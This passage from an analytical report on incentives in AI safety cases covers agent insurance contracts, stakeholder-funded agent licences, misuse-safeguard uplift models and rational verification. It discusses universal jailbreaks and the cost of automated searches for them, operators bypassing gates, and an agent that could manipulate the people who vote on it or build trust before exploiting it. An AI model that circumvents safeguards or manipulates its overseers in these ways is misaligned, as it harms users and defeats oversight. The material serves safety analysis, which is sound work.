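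Suppose that a valid request incurs an expected toll of 5 and brings the operator business worth 2, and that a failed request costs it 1 in delay. A valid request then pays 2 − 5 = −3, and a failed one pays −1. The operator gains 2 for every request that fails. In general, failing pays when

expected toll > business value + cost of failure.

Chen's clause sends each failed request to a human and charges the operator a fee. In this example, a fee of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 removes the gain. But the insurer usually doesn't know what a request is worth to the operator or what a failure costs it. A fee equal to the expected toll, 5, is enough for any values of those two figures whose sum isn't negative. However, honest operators would also pay this higher fee, and one whose requests failed by accident 1% of the time would pay an average of 0.05 per request.

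When a request is ambiguous, the gate sets aside the largest reserve that any plausible reading requires. For example, if a request could be either a $400 refund, with a reserve of $200, or an email committing the firm to a $400 invoice, with a reserve of $400, the gate sets aside $400. Chen's gate in *Insuring Every Action* compares up to five plausible readings this way. It reserves nothing for output with no plausible reading, so only the fee covers that output.

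Some measurements suggest the problem is real. In a pilot of six runs, Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests every time. In a larger set of 25 runs, its failure rate was about 36%, while gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 had no such failures. Each failed request avoided an average reserve of about 7,131. Chen used this figure to test 48 combinations of assumed value for a successful request and assumed cost for a failed one, and the operator did better when requests failed in 45 of them. For instance, with a value of 1,350 and a failure cost of 500, the operator's payoff per step was −5,781 with a reliable model and −500 with a model that always failed. A fee of about 5,282 would remove the difference.

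Those results depend heavily on treating the whole reserve as a cost to the operator. A destructive action caused a loss of roughly 1,350, and the reserve was about five times that. If the operator paid a toll of only 1,350, the toll would be less than the combined business value and failure cost of 1,850, and the operator would have no reason to want failures. An insurer therefore needs the fee more when it sets its tolls more cautiously.

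### Declaring the wrong model

An insurer wants to charge more for a model that breaks things more often, which gives the operator a reason to declare a better model than the one it runs. Chen's contract offers a menu with one entry for each class of model. Each entry sets the safe defaults and the toll schedule, and both are stricter for models that produce more invalid requests or attempt more destructive actions. At the end of the period, the insurer compares the observed behaviour with the behaviour expected of the declared model.

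In the paper's example, the toll on $1,000 of refunds is 50% for a reliable model and 70% for an unreliable one. An operator that runs the unreliable model owes $700, but it can save $200 by declaring the model reliable. If the insurer detects the lie with probability 0.3, the compliance condition, applied here to the declaration, requires a penalty of at least 200 / 0.3 ≈ $667.

With more than two models, the penalty for falsely declaring model r must deter every operator that might be tempted to declare it:

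penalty for declaring r = the largest value of (gain from declaring r) / (chance of detection), over all other models.

The required penalty depends on the largest ratio of gain to detection probability, which may not be the ratio for the lie with the largest gain. Suppose a third model resembles the reliable one so closely that the insurer detects the lie only 10% of the time, and that the lie saves $100. Dividing $100 by 10% gives $1,000, so the penalty must rise from $667 to $1,000. At that level, every operator does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, and the one with the strongest temptation is indifferent. If a profitable lie can't be detected, no finite penalty works, and the insurer has to improve its checks or remove the entry from the menu.

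Chen also assumes that the check never accuses an honest operator, which is optimistic for a statistical comparison over a limited number of actions.

### The combined contract, and who will sign it

To combine the clauses, Chen first proves that those against splitting, late defaults, spreading and failed requests work whichever model the operator has declared. This requires a fee for failures that is high enough for every pairing of actual and declared model. The operator can then choose only what to declare, and the penalty makes declaring truthfully its best option. The penalty must also account for differences in premiums. If declaring the reliable model also lowered the premium by $100, lying would gain the operator $300, and the minimum penalty would be $1,000.

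The resulting theorem is that honest compliance is weakly dominant, meaning it pays the operator at least as much as any mixture of the five tactics. Besides observable common control and detectable lies, the theorem requires the operator to run a single model for the whole period. Switching models counts as a new declaration and triggers another check. This is awkward for the many operators that rent a model from a developer, because an unannounced update could put them in breach through no choice of their own.

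None of this matters if the operator refuses to sign. Let S be what the insured deployment is worth to the operator, after tolls but before the premium, compared with its best alternative. Let D be the amount by which expected tolls exceed the insurer's expected claims and overheads. Chen assumes that neither is negative and sets the premium at

P = αS − βD,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the operator's gain that the insurer takes, and β is the share of surplus tolls that it returns. The operator is willing to sign under any of these premiums, and the insurer at least breaks even on average as long as αS + (1 − β)D, averaged over the operators it insures, is not negative. The table shows three versions for S = £1,000 and D = £200.

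| α and β | Premium | Operator keeps | Insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | £1,000 | £0 | £1,200 |
| 1 and 1 | £800 | £200 | £1,000 |
| 0 and 1 | −£200 | £1,200 | £0 |

Because the premium is negative, the insurer pays the operator at the start, which many insurers' rules would not allow. Chen leaves a version restricted to positive premiums for later work. Chen also assumes that tolls cover costs on average. Chen's earlier guarantee leaves a small chance that losses exceed the reserves, and an insurer would need an extra margin or reinsurance to cover that risk.

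An operator that lost 3 on every valid request, as in the example of failed requests, would normally not sign the contract. But suppose the insurer returned 4 per request in advance because the tolls were far above the insurer's costs. An honest operator would then earn 1 per request and would sign, while one whose requests all failed would earn 3. A rebate can therefore lead an operator to sign a contract under which it earns more by cheating. Even without a rebate, an operator that profits from most requests might want the expensive ones to fail.

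### Why a contract nobody can game may still be unsafe

Chen warns that a strategy-proof contract does not guarantee safety. It can leave the operator no reason to cheat while users still trick the agent into doing harm. For example, a shopper could persuade the refund agent to pay a false £200 claim even if the operator had declared its model correctly and paid every toll.

In the paper's test where Kimi-K2.5 kept producing invalid requests, gpt-4.1-mini, running without a gate, carried out an average of 0.8 destructive actions per run and caused a mean loss of $1,080. The fee for failed requests pushes the operator to replace Kimi-K2.5, which did little, with gpt-4.1-mini, which did damage. This is reasonable if the gate then blocks or correctly prices the damage, since a useless agent is no achievement. But all of the safety then comes from the gate and its estimates, and the incentive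 clauses add none by themselves.

The list of five tactics also omits the refund operator's most obvious one, sending payments around the gate. Chen's proof on spreading exposure assumes that every priced action belongs to some account that the insurer can see. *Insuring Every Action* similarly leaves stolen credentials and a compromised payment system to other defences. So the contract deters an operator from misusing the gate, but something else, such as the payment provider or a separate sanction, has to stop the operator from bypassing it.

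Chen names a sixth tactic that the theorem doesn't cover. The gate derives its upper estimates of risk from past actions, and an operator that could choose those actions might pick harmless ones to make the estimates too low. Chen suggests that an auditor collect a separate sample for the estimates. This gap is serious for a safety case because low estimates would undermine both the budget theorem and the insurer's prices.

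### Letting stakeholders fund the agent

Chen's contract has two parties, so the shops have no say in whether the agent runs. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives that decision to the people the agent affects. In each period, supporters and objectors contribute money or credits to opposite sides. If the supporters win, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing, and its hardware stops when the licence runs out.

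The method counts breadth of support more than wealth. If supporters contribute x₁, x₂ and so on, their effective support is

S⁺ = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²,

and the objectors' effective support, S⁻, follows the same formula. The gate lets the agent run when three conditions hold:

- An outside authority has certified that the agent is operating within safe limits.
- S⁺ reaches a minimum level, so that a handful of backers cannot authorise an agent nobody else cares about.
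- S⁺ − S⁻ reaches a required margin, which is higher for starting an agent than for letting one continue.

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The objector has put in more money, 36 against 20, but the supporters lead by 64 because S⁺ = (5 × 2)² = 100 and S⁻ = 36. If the agent needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue, it starts. If one supporter then leaves, S⁺ falls to 64 and the lead to 28, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a second leaves, the lead falls to zero and the agent stops.

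A larger lead releases more computing, up to a safety ceiling. Technical evaluations set this ceiling, and no contribution can raise it. If each unit of lead released 10 hours of computing and the ceiling were 500 hours, the lead of 64 would release 500 hours, not 640.

Because of the square roots, one person can gain influence by posing as several. If the objector posed as nine people contributing 4 each, S⁻ would rise from 36 to 324 and the agent would not run. Chandra and colleagues therefore assume a reliable way to verify that contributors are distinct human beings. Chen's contract has a similar weakness, since the insurer has to recognise when several accounts belong to one operator.

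Objectors also lose their contributions if the agent runs, which could hide some of the opposition. In that case, the money from both sides goes towards the agent's computing and oversight. If the agent doesn't run, everyone gets a refund, and early contributors get a bonus. Under the paper's payoff formula, an objector who expects to lose does best to contribute as little as possible. The theorem that the gate follows breadth-weighted preferences avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and by considering only equilibria in which objectors would mobilise fully whenever that could stop the agent.

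### The deployer's bond

The deployer, or operator, posts a bond before the agent runs. If an adjudicator finds that an authorised run caused harm, the deployer forfeits the bond to the objectors who were harmed. Harmed people who contributed nothing to the objecting side receive nothing. In exchange for posting the bond, the deployer has its liability capped at that amount, unless it goes outside the authorised limits, in which case its liability is unlimited. Chandra and colleagues intend this "safe harbour" to encourage deployers to join, but acknowledge that it provides no incentive where the law outside the scheme is weak.

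The cap can bring back the judgment-proof problem by design. With a bond of £20,000, the earlier £2,000 safeguard, which halves a 10% chance of a £100,000 loss, would save the deployer only £1,000 on average, so the deployer wouldn't buy it. The bond would have to be at least £40,000 to change that decision. A separate limit on the possible harm would again solve the problem, but the limit here is on computing, a poor substitute for a limit on money when a single short request can trigger a £10,000 payment.

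Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether anyone was harmed. Establishing harm requires an audit or something like a court, and Chandra and colleagues let the parties challenge and appeal its findings. They restrict the scheme to agents that affect an identifiable community, whose effects are reversible, whose outcomes someone can check, and whose use is the subject of real disagreement. An agent that allocates electricity on a municipal grid fits well. Consumer chatbots don't fit because they have no bounded community, and personal assistants don't fit because they serve only one person. The scheme also excludes weapons, adversarial trading agents and anything else that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

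The main open problem is that the agent may influence the people who vote on it. It could persuade them directly, fake popular support, or behave well for several periods to build a reputation and then exploit it. Ordinary public projects, such as bridges, don't have this problem because they can't influence votes on their own funding. Settling the bond on verified outcomes instead of opinion helps, as does a rule that an objection triggers a pause and a review. Chandra and colleagues have no proof that any version of the scheme resists manipulation. The safety ceiling limits what an agent could win this way, provided the agent can't also influence whoever sets the ceiling.

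### What insurers offered in 2026

Commercial insurance has only begun to deal with agents that act on their own. A policy that the insurer Cowbell will start selling to American businesses on 1 January 2027 covers what the company calls an "AI Incident". Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) explains that this includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or failing to stay within established controls. The policy can pay for money lost in unapproved transactions, bills run up by an agent stuck in a loop and claims by third parties. It would cover many of the refund agent's accidents.

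An operator's insurance policy may cover some fines and punitive damages where the law permits. A fine that the insurer pays does little to deter the operator, so a safety case that relies on fines should establish which ones the policy covers.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans something closer to Chen's design. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A firm that runs the gate and pays when it fails has a strong incentive to maintain it. Customers could still send actions around the gate, so Harbor would need to detect those actions or exclude them from coverage.

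These products respond to gaps in older policies. In *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, Rosanes (2026) links the launch to the spread of AI exclusions drafted by ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Yet most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from policies that weren't designed for such agents, according to an industry report cited by Recamara (2026) in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*.

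Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. A typical cyber policy pays after a security breach, so it may not cover a loss that an agent causes using access its owner gave it. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell narrower cover for problems such as a model that performs worse than promised. Insurers find all of these risks hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from. Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes four government interventions to help an American market develop.

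Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a £10,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay £100,000. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than £200,000 is below 1 in 500. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying £10 million. With a proven cap on each operator's losses, the insurer would know the most it could owe, which would make the risk easier to reinsure. It would still have to check whether all 1,000 operators use the same gate, since one bug in it could remove every cap on the same day.

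## What users do when a limit costs them time or money

Sanctions and insurance terms can influence the operator because it is identifiable, has money to lose and is bound by a contract. The refund agent's users, however, are thousands of shoppers about whom the operator knows little. A safety case can assume that these users might do anything, that they will take only actions from a plausible set, or that they weigh costs against benefits.

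The proof of the £10,000 limit already allows for anything shoppers might claim. But the limit applies to everyone, so once fraudsters have used up the month's money, honest shoppers also have to wait for a reviewer. And where a user's own actions can cause the harm, there may be no guarantee that holds for every possible action.

### Plausible actions as a set

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) takes the second approach. It treats a conversation as a game in which the AI system and the person take turns acting. Each action can change the world, the person's beliefs and the AI's understanding of the situation. The designer specifies which situations count as failures, such as injury or financial ruin, and which human actions the AI must be prepared for in each situation. These can be all the actions a person could take, or only those a reasonable person would take.

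A situation is safe if the AI has a strategy that avoids failure whatever the person does within the set. Let ℓ be the margin of safety, which is negative in a failure. The value of the game is

V = max over AI strategies of (min over human strategies of (the lowest ℓ at any time)),

and the situation is safe when V ≥ 0. The inner minimum means that the AI prepares for the worst person in the set, not the average one.

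In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food in a microwave, where a metal bowl could start a fire. The child might respond in three ways.

| How the child behaves | Advice: "use a bowl" | Advice: "use a microwave-safe bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a suitable bowl without being told | Safe | Safe |
| Takes the nearest bowl unless told otherwise | Unsafe | Safe |
| Uses a metal bowl despite the advice | Unsafe | Unsafe |

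If the set contains only the first row, both answers pass. With the first two rows, only the specific advice passes. With all three, neither does, and refusing to answer might not help either, since the child could still put metal in the microwave. The set has to be large enough for the guarantee to hold for real children, but small enough for a guarantee to be possible.

An AI that always played the cautious strategy would not be very useful, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose a filter that works on the same principle as the backup controllers in guaranteed safe AI. The filter replaces any output after which a cautious fallback could no longer keep the person safe. They prove that if the fallback is safe at the start and people stay within the set, the system never enters a situation that the AI would recognise as a possible failure. A chatbot may not recognise every failure, such as a remark that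 hurts someone who doesn't reply. Engineers had built such filters only for physical systems. A chatbot's filter would have to learn its models of people from data, so Bajcsy and Fisac expect its assurances to be statistical for the foreseeable future.

The set needs no probabilities, and it protects people who behave unusually as well as those who behave typically. But it doesn't show how often people will behave in ways it doesn't include. If that happens in one conversation in a million, a service with 100 million conversations a week will have about 100 such conversations each week.

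### What safeguards cost an attacker

Estimating those frequencies requires some account of why people act. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on time. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that its safeguards take up so much of would-be attackers' time that the assistant adds little risk.

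The case covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic checks on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for newly found weaknesses. Most of these measures are standard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) also lists monitoring and access control among current practices, along with filtering the training data.

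The estimate of added risk, which they call the uplift model, has four steps:

1. **Time and success.** Experts estimate p_none(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it without the assistant. Using tests of what the model can do, they also estimate p_pre(t), the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
2. **Willingness.** Experts estimate f(t), the distribution of how much time people will spend.
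3. **The shift.** Testers measure E(r), the time it takes to get r harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. Someone who makes Q requests a week would need r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them. The curve with safeguards, p_post, therefore satisfies p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).
4. **Added risk.** With a attempts a year and damage D per success, the expected harm is R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The added risk is R computed with p_post minus R computed with p_none.

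The third step depends on the testers' incentives as well as their skill. A tester who finds nothing makes the assistant look safer, which benefits the developer. Clymer and colleagues therefore pay contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk, bar them from owning shares in the developer and drop those who perform much worse than their peers. Testers also have at least the resources and information that a novice would have. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer separately measures the delay that bans cause and adds it to the testers' times.

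### Three groups of users

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some large fraud, and each success causes £1 million of damage. Someone using the assistant makes ten requests in each week of useful work. The safeguards add one working day per request, or two weeks for every week of work, so someone willing to spend twelve weeks gets only four weeks of work done.

| | Casual | Persistent | Determined |
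|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Weeks each person will spend | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Weeks of useful work with safeguards | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Chance of success without the assistant | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance with the assistant, no safeguards | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance with the assistant and safeguards | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Added successes a year, no safeguards | 9 | 16.2 | 5 |
| Added successes a year, with safeguards | 0 | 0 | 1 |

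The safeguards cut the added harm from £30.2 million a year to £1 million. They make casual users give up and slow persistent ones until using the assistant is no better than working without it. All of the remaining added risk comes from ten people.

This makes the result depend heavily on the number of determined users. If there were 30 of them and 880 casual users, the added harm would triple to £3 million, even though the estimate for the whole population would be off by only two percentage points. Harm can be concentrated in practice. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Form Without Function* (2026) traced 20.5% of toxic, manipulative or malicious items to the ten worst of 30,528 accounts. Those accounts belong to software, so the figure is only an analogy for human attackers.

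### How the estimate can fail

Researchers can't survey would-be attackers about how long they would persist, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts from comparable events, and reports much disagreement among experts about how seriously to take attackers who work alone. Historical cases are also limited as evidence of persistence, because someone who gave up after a month usually left no record.

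Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts, but a useful assistant might lead more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) built nine models of cyber risk and found that AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. In the fraud example, a 50% rise in attempts across all groups would increase the added harm with safeguards from £1 million to £2.9 million.

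A bigger problem is that an attacker may have to spend time getting past safeguards only once. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. Its expert needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but seven hours is about one working day, which would hardly slow someone willing to spend twelve weeks, and the method then works for request after request. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its expert, but the argument still depends heavily on bans and quick repairs, because these force an attacker to keep spending time or money.

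Methods of getting around safeguards also spread, and one person's discovery can spare everyone else the time or expense. Attempts that the model treats as independent would then start succeeding together. In the fraud example, the added harm would rise towards £30.2 million, mostly from casual and persistent users whom the safeguards had been holding back.

AI can lower the cost of finding a method. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, automated the search against four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for the weakest model. For the two strongest, FAR.AI found no universal method and estimated that finding one would take more than $14,000. The figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's own toolkit but makes little effort to refine the attacks. Even so, $14,000 is within a novice's budget as the safety case defines it, so a time-based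 curve may miss people who would pay for a search instead of spending more time. If automation halved the delay in the fraud example, persistent users would get six weeks of useful work done and determined users would get eighteen. If an attempt with the unprotected assistant succeeds 6% of the time after six weeks and 30% after eighteen, the added harm would be £5.6 million.

Attackers can also switch to a weaker model, which matters for the uplift model because it compares the world with the assistant to the world without it. If a rival already offered an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, there would be 33 successful frauds a year anyway, and this developer's assistant would add none, even if the developer removed all its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework already makes its risk assessment depend on other developers' behaviour, and warn that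 one company's weak standards pressure others to match them. A regulator could avoid this by asking what the total risk would be if every developer used the same safeguards.

### Responding before the harm arrives

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with very uncertain parameters, and they supplement the risk estimate made before release with testing throughout deployment. The developer deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. It then keeps testing the safeguards, using testers who watch for newly published methods as attackers would. If the tests predict that risk will cross the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restrict access. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that rewarding people who report weaknesses could provide this ongoing evidence about the safeguards.

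A month can be fast enough because the people in this model need time to do harm. For example, a persistent fraudster might have spent twelve weeks doing four weeks' worth of useful work when the safeguards suddenly fail. A 20% chance of success takes twelve weeks of useful work, so the fraudster needs eight more weeks, instead of the 24 it would have taken with the safeguards working. Clymer and colleagues simulated many such attempts, starting at random times. With their example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards failed completely, which leaves two months to spare.

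The margin disappears for harms that take days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. The margin also depends on the developer acting, and their evidence that it will do so within a month is its own written policy. But restricting access to a popular product would cost the developer a lot of revenue, so this claim needs the same scrutiny of gains and sanctions as the refund operator's promise to use the gate.

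### When well-meaning people go around a limit

Most people who get around a safety measure mean no harm, but they are busy and it slows them down. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Some developers turned off every prompt, using a setting that Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

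According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of prompts. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. It is more informative when the share of bad requests is known. For example, if 5% of the refund claims that reach a human reviewer are false and the reviewer approves 97% of all claims, at least two in five false claims get through, even if every rejected claim is false.

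Anthropic responded by letting Claude decide on permissions, with automatic safeguards that check actions before they run. It reports that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The safety case now assumes that the software is accurate instead of that people are paying attention, and engineers can test the software repeatedly. The change also removes much of the annoyance that led people to turn the checks off.

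Staff may avoid a rule because following it gives them extra work or risk. Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, analyses hospital wards that have a free bed. A ward can report the bed, which helps patients move through the hospital, or hide it. Reporting brings the ward a new admission, which adds to its work and risk. If the other wards are hiding their beds, one ward's reporting does little for the hospital, so hiding is the best response.

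Suppose a ward loses 5 by reporting its beds and 2 by hiding them, and gains nothing from either while other wards hide theirs. Ercole compares three ways of using AI to change this.

| Change | Ward's payoff from reporting | Ward's payoff from hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −2 |
| Software saves the ward 1 in effort either way | −4 | −1 |
| Monitoring gives a 20% chance of a penalty of 10 for hiding | −5 | −4 |
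| The hospital commits extra staff in advance, cutting the cost of reporting to 1 | −1 | −2 |

Saving effort makes everyone's day easier but leaves hiding 3 better than reporting. Monitoring works only if the expected penalty is at least 3, and wards may find ways to make hiding harder to notice. The last change meets Ercole's condition for reporting to become a best response:

benefit of reporting − its cost with the hospital's support ≥ benefit of hiding − its cost.

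Ercole concludes that if this holds for every ward, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report. But the condition compares the choices while the other wards are hiding beds, so they also need to be compared when the others report. Suppose that smoother patient flow is then worth 4 to a ward that reports and 6 to one that hides, because a ward that hides can keep its spare bed for its own patients. Reporting is then worth 4 − 1 = 3 overall and hiding 6 − 2 = 4, so each ward would go back to hiding. The hospital would have to cut the burden of reporting to zero to make the two choices equal.

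Ercole's model is deliberately simple and uses no data from wards, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests a practical test for a safety case. Suppose the refund operator's support staff must complete an hour of paperwork whenever the gate blocks an honest refund, but can send the same customer a voucher from another system in a minute. Shortening the paperwork would be more dependable than threatening to punish staff who use vouchers this way, because it would work even when nobody was checking.

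### Misuse that designers should expect

Engineers call some of this behaviour reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. Safety standards require designers to consider it, so a warning in the manual is not enough. In terms of Bajcsy and Fisac's game, such misuse belongs in the set of actions that the system has to handle.

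Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. A safety argument that assumed drivers would do so would fail, because a system that drives well for hours gives them reason to look away. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. When the agency closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part.

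Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers' attention. After further crashes in updated cars, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the update and drivers could easily reverse it.

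## Checking incentives by machine

The incentive arguments so far fit into tables small enough to check by hand. With more parties and more steps, it is easy to miss a sequence of moves that lets someone profit from breaking the rules. Computer scientists have therefore built tools that check claims about incentives automatically. The results still apply only if the parties' real aims and options match those in the model.

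### From every run to every equilibrium

In model checking, a widely used form of automatic verification, engineers describe a system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. A program then checks whether a property holds on every run, meaning every sequence of states that the moves allow. One such property is the invariant that refunds stay within £10,000.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that this test is often the wrong one for self-interested parties, because some runs require a party to act against its own interests. They propose rational verification, which considers only the runs that arise when the parties' strategies form an equilibrium. The program can check whether the property holds in at least one equilibrium or in every equilibrium.

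Suppose the refund operator's gate signs each refund it approves. The payment provider can pay every instruction, pay only signed ones, or pay nothing. It earns £100 a month if it pays the refunds, but it owes the shops £1,000 if it pays unsigned ones. The operator saves £5,000 by going around the gate and loses £8,000 of business if no refunds go out. The operator's payoff is listed first.

| | Provider pays everything | Provider pays only signed refunds | Provider pays nothing |
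|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator uses the gate** | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | −8,000, 0 |
| **Operator goes around the gate** | 5,000, −900 | −3,000, 0 | −3,000, 0 |

The property that the provider never pays an unsigned refund holds in both of the table's equilibria. In one, the operator uses the gate and the provider pays only signed refunds. In the other, the operator goes around the gate and the provider pays nothing. Ordinary model checking would reject the property because the provider pays an unsigned refund in the bottom-left cell, but that cell is not an equilibrium, since the provider would do better to stop paying.

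Customers get their refunds in some equilibria but not all. If the operator and the provider settle into one where customers don't, neither gains by changing its behavior alone. The operator gains nothing by signing refunds that the provider won't pay, and the provider gains nothing by agreeing to pay signed refunds when the operator signs none.

A safety case that relies on a limit on harm needs the limit to hold in every equilibrium, because nobody controls which one the parties reach. Checking whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium is still useful for finding faults, because a tool can search for an equilibrium that breaks the limit. If the tool proves that none exists, the limit holds in every equilibrium.

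In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) study a variant in which one party follows a fixed program and the others respond rationally. This suits a gate, because everyone can know its procedure in advance. They also warn that if no equilibrium exists, any claim about every equilibrium is true. The earlier inspection game had no equilibrium unless the players chose at random, so a tool that allowed only fixed choices would confirm both that the operator uses the gate in every equilibrium and that the operator never uses it.

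Their remedy is to consider the responses that come closest to being an equilibrium. In the inspection game, these are for the operator to use the gate and the inspector to check. The inspector could gain only £600 by staying away, while in every other cell somebody could gain at least £5,000 by switching. The operator would therefore pass this stricter test, even though it bypasses the gate in one month out of ten when the players can choose at random. A safety case has to state which kinds of strategy its analysis allows.

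### What EVE can check

Gutierrez and colleagues built the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) to answer these questions. The user supplies a model of what each party can do, a goal for each party and the property to check. The goals and the property are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, the provider's goal might be "always, if a payment goes out, it has a signature". EVE reports whether an equilibrium exists and whether the property holds in some or every equilibrium. It can also produce strategies for the parties.

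Parties that achieve their goals have no reason to change course. A run is therefore an equilibrium if, whenever a party that fails its goal changes course, the others can still prevent it from achieving that goal. EVE turns this condition into two-player games on graphs, which existing algorithms can solve.

The other parties may not want to carry out their threat. For instance, the provider might threaten to close the operator's account forever after one unsigned refund, although this would cost the provider years of fees. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each party's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game, including points the parties never reach. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium, so a limit that holds in all ordinary equilibria also holds in all subgame-perfect ones.

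The main obstacle is computing time. With goals in full temporal logic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Ordinary model checking with the same logic needs memory that grows only polynomially with n.

Simpler goals make incentives much easier to check by machine. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) analyses several restricted versions of the search for an equilibrium with a given property.

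| Parties' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any temporal-logic formula | Any temporal-logic formula | Doubly exponential time |
| "If these events keep happening, so do those" | Any temporal-logic formula | Polynomial memory |
| "If these events keep happening, so do those" | Same restricted form | Polynomial time for a fixed number of parties |
| Highest long-run average payoff | Any temporal-logic formula | Polynomial memory |
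| Highest long-run average payoff | Restricted form | NP-complete |

An engineer can express a loss ceiling in the restricted form by adding a marker to the model. The marker switches on when losses exceed the ceiling and never switches off. "The marker is off infinitely often" then means the same as "losses never exceed the ceiling".

Hidden information is a more serious problem, because with more than two parties it makes the question undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system. This applies to the refund agent, because the operator, the provider and the inspector all make choices, and the inspector can't see a bypass without checking. An analyst can still settle particular cases, or simplify the model until a tool can handle it. Brice and colleagues prove that their problem is also undecidable when each party tries to keep a running total, such as money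 or fuel, from falling below zero. If the totals have a fixed maximum, a tool can avoid this by listing every possible value.

EVE assumes that every party sees everything, and it treats each goal as either met or not met, so it can't compare a saving of £5,000 with a 25% chance of losing £20,000. For now, these methods suit small models of an arrangement, with a few parties and a few kinds of action, rather than a company's full software.

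### Closing a payment channel

Researchers have checked the incentives in Bitcoin's Lightning Network in more detail. Two people, Alice and Bob, put money into a shared account called a channel. They pay each other by signing new balances privately, and they use the public blockchain only to open and close the channel. They can close it without a wait by signing a closing transaction together, or either can close it alone by publishing the latest balance and then waiting for the money. If Alice publishes an old balance that favours her, Bob can use the waiting period to prove that it is old and take everything in the channel, although he has to pay a transaction fee.

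*Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) models this closing stage as a game. In a simplified version, suppose Alice is entitled to £600 and Bob to £400. Closing is worth £2 to each of them, waiting costs Alice £1, and the fee for proving fraud is £20. Alice also has an old balance that would give her an extra £100. Each person's payoff is measured relative to what they are entitled to.

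| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes alone, honestly | None needed | £1 | £2 |
| Proposes a fair joint closing | Signs | £2 | £2 |
| Proposes a fair joint closing | Ignores it | −£600 | −£400 |
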